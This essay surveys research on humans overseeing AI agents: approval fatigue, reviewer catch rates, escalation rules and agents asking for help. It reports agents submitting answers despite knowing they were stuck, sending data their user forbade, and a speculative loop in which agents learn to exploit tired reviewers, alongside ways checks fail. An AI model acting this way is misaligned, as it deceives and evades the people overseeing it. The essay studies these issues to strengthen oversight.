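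Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is cut off.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). But another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to carry on alone.

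The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers less favorably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is four extra interruptions per hundred turns. Better monitoring may not be the only cause, since experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing that setting. Anthropic groups both rates by users' experience, so the figures don't show whether the users who stopped approving each action were the ones who interrupted more.

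No one also measured whether users interrupted the right actions. The rate would still be 9% if users stopped the agent's good work and let its mistakes through. To judge the change of method, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group caught.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as sending an email) made through its API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex.

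Claude itself assigned these labels. Researchers who checked a sample by hand found that it was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound, and "involved" does not mean that a person approved the action. The data cover one provider, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to test for and undo. At the same rate, the hospital's agents would take eight irreversible actions an hour, but a network that spends money would probably take more.

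A separate study by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), covered 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields. It found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These findings are consistent with fairly close human supervision, but they are less useful for understanding networks in which agents pass work along a chain with no person in between.

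### How many machines one person can handle

In management, span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents, asking how many a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They expect the answer to depend on the field, the goal and how much an organisation will pay for reliability.

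Robotics researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, and many of them use a measure called fan-out. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to attend to it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

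Each robot takes IT minutes of the person's time in every NT + IT minutes, which leaves NT minutes for the others. If a buying agent can work alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person could in theory handle (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 such agents.

This assumes that no two agents need help at once and that the person always notices when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added delays from vehicles queuing for attention, operators reorienting themselves and operators losing track of the situation. In their simulation, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track. The number still fell by 36% in a system that acted unless the operator vetoed it, which should shorten the queues. Similar reductions would bring the ten buying agents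 down to about three or six.

In experiments, the number of robots one person can oversee varies widely with the task. Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in a search task with simulated robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). In a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was only 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could, which means the robot took up about 60% of a person's time without planning and 43% with it.

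Cummings and colleagues compared nine simulation studies, eight of drones or missiles and one of air traffic control. Operators who had some help with navigation and approved the software's suggestions for the mission could handle four or five vehicles. In the studies where operators handled 8 to 12, the software navigated on its own or did so unless the operator vetoed it. The comparison is rough, because the team assigned the levels of automation afterwards and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

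A larger span of control can also mean worse oversight. In one of the studies, which went up to four drones, operators performed better and had a better understanding of the situation when they approved actions than when they could only veto them. Cummings and colleagues also describe how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had confusing displays, too little training and about 15 seconds to veto a decision. Giving them more launchers to supervise would have increased their span of control without improving their oversight.

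One person can direct far more machines by giving orders to groups. In a US military exercise in November 2021, a single commander directed about 100 ground robots and drones through missions in a mock town. The commander could order a survey of a building, for example, and software would choose suitable robots nearby, which would plan their own routes. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) classified the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates. Only two trained commanders took part.

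The hospital's director does something similar by telling the agents to keep two weeks of supplies on every ward. This one rule covers thousands of orders, but the director never sees them. The swarm results likewise show that commanders could complete their missions without constant overload, but not how often they would notice one robot doing the wrong thing.

### Running several AI agents at once

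The evidence on AI agents is newer and comes mostly from programmers. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, eight of whom typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most any of them had run side by side was eight, although one also sent small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work. One could not remember what they had told an agent by the time they returned to it.

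Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and flags those that need attention. They tested it with 16 other developers, who had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes for a similar set without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of completed tasks rose from 4.19 to 5.69. But participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They didn't have to review the code or merge it into a larger project, so the experiment measured how many agents people could keep busy, which may be more than they could properly check.

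An earlier experiment, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), did test how well people check agents' work. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. A manager who saw only the speed and confidence might assign them more agents.

Small tasks also make oversight easier. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of whom worked at the same technology company, mostly gave agents work small enough to review afterwards, so they could choose whether to watch it live. Longer tasks may need more monitoring. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overwhelm human review long before a failure gets through. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. A 20-minute experiment would be unlikely to detect either problem.

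For the hospital, how much of the agents' work needs a person probably matters more than how many agents there are. It has only three, as many as a typical developer in these interviews ran, but together they take 1,000 actions an hour. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The same team of reviewers could therefore cover about a third more work from the second system, a difference that would have been hard to predict from the accuracy scores.

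## Do people really check what agents ask them to approve?

Suppose the hospital required approval for all 1,000 actions in an hour and hired enough reviewers to check them. If five of the actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject those five and approve the other 99.5%. A careless reviewer who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%, only half a percentage point more.

More generally, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, r the reviewer's reliability, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects a harmless request. Then:

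approval rate = 1 − hr − (1 − h)f

When 0.5% of requests are harmful (h = 0.005), rejecting all of them instead of none (raising r from 0 to 1) lowers the approval rate by only 0.5 percentage points. Small differences in how often people reject harmless requests (f) easily hide that. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, so they reject 30 in every 1,000. If harmful requests were as rare there as in the hospital, five of those 1,000 would be harmful, and at least 25 of the 30 rejections would be of harmless requests, perhaps because the user had changed their mind. The users might have caught all five harmful requests or none.

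Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may be asking for fewer things worth refusing. To find out whether reviewers check, someone has to know which requests are harmful and count how many of those the reviewers stop.

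### One dangerous command

In a coding study published in August 2026, Anthropic used a planted error, which is a known fault that tests whether reviewers catch it without affecting anything outside the test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

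Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but the rate fell to about 5% among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

A hospital reviewer with 7.2 seconds per request would reach the fiftieth request after six minutes. If r then stayed at 0.05, the reviewers would stop one in every 20 harmful actions, or about one every four hours.

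Hospital staff might do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing of their own. Someone who could lose a month of their own work, or their employer's money, has more reason to read each prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated might also take more care than usual. The decline within sessions may have more than one cause, since the people who click fastest reach their fiftieth prompt soonest, and they may have been careless from the start.

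Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A month earlier, according to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main categories of risk. This interest is a reason for someone without a stake in the product to repeat the experiment, preferably on people's own projects, though it doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143.

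Some evidence comes from real work. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, so the figure doesn't measure how often approval fails in general, but it shows that people approve serious mistakes when the damage is real.

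### Prompts that people switch off or cannot judge

By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 users, 13 said they choose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

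Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, warns that commercial agents encourage it by relying heavily on repeated approval. Often the only alternative they offer is an AI reviewer over which the user has little control. Fatigue can lead people to rubber-stamp requests, approving them without considering whether to refuse, or to grant permanent permissions that they would have refused if they had thought about them.

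*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not explain what the action would do (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of something going wrong, it does not measure how often approval works.

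According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Paying closer attention would therefore not have helped much in those 31 cases.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the missing information matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the agent is breaking its instructions.

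Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. The extra information therefore raised r, the share of unsafe requests not approved, from 0.45 to about 0.68. It also raised the median decision time from 16 to 39 seconds and slightly reduced approvals of harmless requests, from 91.7% to 87.5%. With only 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference suggests that many bad approvals happen because people lack the information to spot the problem.

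### Checking the wrong thing

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had more time and information, and still missed most of the hidden defects. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%.

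In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the required tests, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its own work. In one task, a program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but trying a cancelled charge would not.

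In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In a few others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A reviewer therefore has to choose a useful check, understand its result and act on it, and most failures came at the first step.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of 43 misses (79%). In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Their confidence likely came from passing tests, but the tests passed whether or not the defect was fixed, even when rerun.

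Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects and the six beginners 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

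### Why the results differ so much

People did considerably better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 adults from outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. They saw a plain-language description of what each action would do. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

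| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | A defect that passed the tests | 1 task in 3 | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | An unsafe action | 1 request in 2 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | An action nobody had asked for | 7 requests in 18 | 60% |

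The lowest catch rate comes from the study in which bad requests were rarest. That fits the idea that people stop looking for things they seldom find, but the studies also differ in participants, tasks and prompts, so the table can't establish that rarity caused the low rate. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, which left little time for fatigue.

The studies also differed in what they counted as a mistake. Yan's counted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, though many travellers would welcome it, and 30 of the 34 participants allowed it. Excluding that call, participants blocked about two thirds of the overreach. The hospital resembles Anthropic's test more than Yan's, because only one in 200 of its requests is harmful. Unlike the reviewers in any of the four studies, the hospital's reviewers do this work every day.

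### What goes wrong in a reviewer's mind

Psychologists had studied most of the causes long before AI agents existed. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people who had only the instruments. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

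People can trust machines too much even when the danger is physical. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. In another experiment, students followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. A hospital reviewer might similarly approve an order marked "urgent, no stock" even though the stock record on the same screen shows 300 boxes.

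Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, also declines with time. In the 1940s, Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. A reviewer who has to spot one bad order in 200 has a similar job.

The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers looks like the same effect, but habit could also produce it. After fifty prompts in a row, the testers had learned that "yes" was the right answer. The difference matters because rest restores a tired person's attention but may leave the habit intact. *Looks Fine to Me* hints that the habit forms quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so it could easily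 be a fluke.

Anchoring is the tendency for a first figure to pull later judgments toward it. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for people who had seen 10 and 45 for those who had seen 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant. An agent's figure is supposed to be relevant, which makes it harder to ignore. If the buying agent requests 400 boxes for a ward that needs 40, a reviewer may feel strict for cutting the order to 300. An ordinary approval gate invites this because the reviewer sees the agent's answer before forming their own.

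Time pressure makes people rely more on whether something sounds plausible. When Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave people only ten seconds to judge whether an argument was logically valid, they relied more on whether its conclusion was believable. Most harmful orders in the hospital would be believable, because an order for ten times the gloves a ward needs still comes from a real ward and names a real supplier.

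### Adopting the machine's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning. In three experiments and a small online replication, they gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

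Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

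The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm, though it also includes puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice no more often with the limit (72.3%) than without it (74.6%), but with the limit, those who rejected it were more likely to give another wrong answer. A reviewer who only has to say "no" might therefore cope with a deadline better than one who also has to correct the order.

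In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, were entered in a lottery and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Surrender therefore depends partly on motivation and feedback, although even these participants accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Hospital reviewers would seldom get immediate feedback, since a bad approval may not be discovered for weeks, if ever.

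The puzzles were short and chosen to mislead people, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in current products. A hospital would soon stop using a purchasing agent that was wrong half the time. With a better agent, reviewers would see fewer mistakes but have more reason to expect the next answer to be right.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. In the classic paper on the subject, "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued from reasoning rather than from an experiment that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle the rare failures. Those are the hardest cases, and operators face them without the daily practice that kept their skills sharp. A pharmacist who no longer orders drugs would gradually forget which quantities are normal and become less able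 to recognise a strange order.

There is now some evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in about 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop.

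In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over the work, people get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. They become worse at both and rely more on superficial signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation. If a company then treats approvals as proof of good work and trains its agents on them, the training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even easier. This resembles the loop in which careless approvals raise a trust score, except that here the approvals change the agent itself.

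Much of their evidence about skills comes from people who used AI for their own work, not from people who oversaw agents. They cite a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. But a student who never learns algebra is in a different position from a pharmacist with twenty years of experience who now checks an agent's orders. The colonoscopy study is closer to the pharmacist's case, because those doctors already had the skill.

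Studies of overseers give only weak support to the claim that they lose skill over the long term. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which is too short for a skill to decay. In *Looks Fine to Me*, frequent users of AI agents were no worse at finding defects than other participants, although a study of 36 people could miss a moderate difference. One person interviewed for the study said their coding skills were "getting rusty". In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but that may be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability.

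The training loop is more speculative. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe it as a possibility and give no example of an agent that learned to exploit tired reviewers in this way. They support it with research showing that people prefer models that agree with them. A developer could create the loop without bad intentions, by using approvals as the measure of success.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a multi-step plan. This shows that reviewing an agent's requests is harder than evaluating search results, but people may still learn to do it well. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for a year or more, count the planted errors they catch, and compare the reviewers with colleagues who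 still place orders by hand.

### When a quick yes makes sense

Approving quickly can also be a reasonable use of time. At two minutes each, checking 1,000 requests takes about 33 hours. If five are harmful and the reviewer catches all of them, each catch takes 6.7 hours, which costs 200 euros at 30 euros an hour. If the reviewer catches only half, the cost per catch doubles. When a typical mistake is a box of the wrong gloves that the supplier will take back, finding it isn't worth 200 euros. Stopping a payment of 10,000 euros to a thief is, so it matters whether people save their attention for requests like that.

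There is some evidence that people check what agents ask them to approve. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests, but when the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%. A plan covers many actions, describes them in ordinary language, and arrives when users still remember what they wanted. Users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch, just as the 97% approval rate for permission requests doesn't measure how many harmful commands they miss. But it does show that these same users don't approve everything.

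The professionals surveyed by Salerno and colleagues describe a similar division of effort. About 77% said that they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant permission to read files. These answers are self-reported, so the 48% who said that they read requests carefully may be overstating their care. Yan's participants, whose choices were recorded, also treated requests differently: 88% approved the call to the airport, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

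Selective attention works only if people notice which requests need it. Yan's participants could see the risk in a public post because the prompt described it plainly. But a request to pay a thief may show the usual supplier's name, a normal amount and a new account number that nobody compares with the old one. Once people have stopped reading, they can miss even an obvious warning, as most of Anthropic's testers did when shown a clearly dangerous command.

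## When should an agent ask a person to decide?

Reviewers can't save their attention for important requests unless something separates those requests from the rest. The agents and the software around them must do part of this sorting, so they need a rule for when to stop and ask a person.

### Weighing a review against a mistake

Suppose an action has a chance p of being harmful, and the harm would cost L. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the average loss is pL. If it escalates, the review costs c, and a reviewer with reliability r still misses a harmful action with probability 1 − r. The average cost is then c + p(1 − r)L. Asking is cheaper when

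c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p·L·r > c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

At a hypothetical American company, a payment agent gets 0.5% of its actions harmfully wrong, the same rate as in the hospital network, and each review costs $5. The company's reviewers might be careful and catch 90% of these errors (r = 0.9), or they might catch only 13.6% (r = 0.136), the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's coding study.

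| Possible loss | Average loss prevented, r = 0.9 | Average loss prevented, r = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $9.00, so review pays | $1.36, so it doesn't |
| $20,000 | $90.00, so review pays | $13.60, so review pays |

Review by careful people is worth its cost once the possible loss reaches about $1,100, and review by careless people once it reaches about $7,400. Under the rule, careless reviewers therefore get fewer actions, but the actions between those two amounts are still risky. A $5,000 payment carries an average loss of $25, of which a careless reviewer would prevent $3.40. Skipping the review saves money, but most of the $25 would be lost either way. The company would do better to improve its reviewers or cap the payments.

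Human review can make up a large part of an agent's running costs. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and language model use made up 20 to 25%.

### What the rule leaves out

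Reviewers also block harmless actions. With f again the chance that they reject a harmless action, and B the cost of each such rejection, the condition becomes

p·L·r > c + (1 − p)·f·B

Suppose the company's careful reviewers reject 3% of harmless payments, and each rejection costs $200 in late fees and extra work. The right side rises from $5 to about $11, so a review that prevents $9 in losses now costs more than it saves.

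Delay also causes harm, and how much depends on how many other requests are waiting. L will be too low if it leaves out the losses of some of the people affected. A hospital that counts only its own money will underestimate the harm of a wrong substitute drug, because the patient bears most of it.

Some reviews are worth keeping even when they fail the test. The Business Times piece points out that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people seldom intervene there. Reviews also supply the evidence behind trust scores, so an organisation that stopped reviewing low-stakes actions would gradually lose the evidence it needs to estimate p.

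### Signals that stand in for risk

Software cannot observe p and L directly, so designers use triggers, which are signals that tell an agent or its surrounding software to escalate.

| Trigger | What it estimates | Example in the hospital | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | p | The buying agent is unsure which glove size a ward wants | The agent is confidently wrong |
| High stakes | L | An invoice exceeds 10,000 euros | Someone splits the invoice into smaller ones |
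| Irreversibility | The part of L that nobody can recover | A payment goes to a new account abroad | Most irreversible actions are harmless |
| Disagreement between agents | p | Two agents report different stock levels | Agents built on one model make the same mistake |
| A falling trust score | p, for everything the agent does | The buying agent's score drops below 0.9 | The score falls only after the damage |

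Luo and Leon-Garcia describe three ways to trigger human review. The written specification can list actions that always need review, an agent can ask for help, and the orchestrator can call for a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs across the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine when a person should decide.

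A trigger that tracks only one part of the rule can rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the buying agent is 60% sure about a 20-euro box of gloves and 99% sure about a 20,000-euro payment. With r at 0.9, reviewing the gloves prevents an average loss of 7.20 euros, and reviewing the payment prevents an average loss of 180 euros. Software that escalated whenever confidence fell below 90% would send the gloves to a reviewer and approve the payment without review.

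Asking a person to review irreversible actions seems to take less reviewer time. At eight such actions an hour, the low estimate from Anthropic's data, the hospital's two reviewers could check them all in 16 minutes of their combined time. But somebody would have to correctly label in advance which actions are irreversible.

### The theory of handing a decision over

Chow's reject rule, which goes back to work from 1957, specifies when a machine should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two answers. Suppose a program sorts invoices into genuine and forged, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining to answer, where c is less than one half. The program should answer "genuine" if the probability that the invoice is genuine exceeds 1 − c, "forged" if that probability is below c,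 and otherwise decline. With c at 0.2, it answers only when one of the two answers is more than 80% likely to be correct.

Chow's rule is the escalation rule with a perfect reviewer. Setting L and r to 1 leaves p > c, where p is the chance that the program's best answer is wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) also describes Chow's rule as the special case in which the expert who takes over is always right.

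Learning to defer, a line of research that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel started in 2018, drops that assumption. Software learns from past cases both how to answer and when to hand over. According to Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the policy that makes the fewest errors defers a case when

chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the software's best answer is right

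An agent's low confidence is a reason to ask a person only if that person is likely to do better. If the agent is 70% sure that a substitute drug is acceptable, and a pharmacist is right about such drugs 95% of the time, it should defer to the pharmacist. If it is 70% sure it has read a blurred invoice correctly, and a clerk would read it correctly 60% of the time, it should keep the case.

The basic version doesn't fully suit agents because it gives every error equal weight and ignores the burden of review. It would treat a mistaken order for gloves the same as a mistaken large payment. It also needs past cases with known answers. Hospitals have these for X-rays confirmed by a later diagnosis, but they may never learn that they approved an overpriced contract.

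### Agents that ask when they are sure

In an experiment by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), language models' confidence did not match the need for a human. Their paper, *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, describes a system for medical safety questions in which language models play nurses, physicians and specialists in up to three tiers. Each model rates a case's risk from low to critical, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. A case can move up if any agent in the tier recommends it or if the tier agrees on it jointly. The agents above may decline the case and send it back with comments.

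Agents tended to report higher confidence when they requested a human clinician. When they reported confidence above about 0.9, they had usually rated the case as high or critical risk. If the system had asked for help only when its agents were unsure, many of these cases would not have reached a doctor.

The result is less surprising given that the confidence score refers to the risk rating. An agent that is 95% sure a case is critical has a strong reason to call a doctor. The agents had also been instructed to escalate high-risk cases, so the finding mainly shows that they followed their instructions.

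It is less clear whether they picked the right cases. Six doctors judged how the system handled 20 triage scenarios, which involve deciding whom to treat first. The doctors agreed moderately about how necessary human oversight had been (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less about whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all about whether the system had dealt with the main risks (−0.10). Adding doctors' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, which supports asking them but doesn't show that the system asked at the best times.

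Removing agents from the lowest tier reduced safety more than removing them from either tier above, and putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked nearly as well as using them everywhere. For the hospital, this is a reason not to use the cheapest model for routine orders, since that model decides which orders any other agent or person considers.

### Do agents know when they need help?

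Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in only 11% it sought approval before acting.

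Asking more questions on harder tasks is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the questions were necessary or well timed, as Anthropic acknowledges. To measure that, researchers need tasks where they already know what information is missing.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, made from existing programming and database problems. Each has three to five "blockers", pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent cannot work out alone. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answers only those that address a blocker.

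An agent could find every blocker by asking about everything, so the benchmark also scores the quality of the questions. Recall (R) is the share of blockers the agent asks about, and precision (P) is the share of its questions that address a blocker. The combined score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an agent finds 80% of the blockers but only 8% of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%, because the formula keeps the score close to the lower of the two numbers.

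In April, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The GPT models tended to build on a wrong belief without noticing that information was missing, whereas Claude often did notice. In 45% of what Scale AI classed as Claude's alignment failures, the model recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A rule that an agent should ask a person when its confidence is low doesn't help if the agent recognises its doubt and continues without asking.

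Models have improved quickly since then. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and Opus 4.6 at 38.33. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved. They can be compared with each other but not with the April results, where Opus 4.6 scored lower. Since solving a task requires clearing all its blockers, the best models now find every gap in most tasks in at least one of several attempts. The score doesn't measure how many needless questions they asked, which matters almost as much for a hospital with two reviewers.

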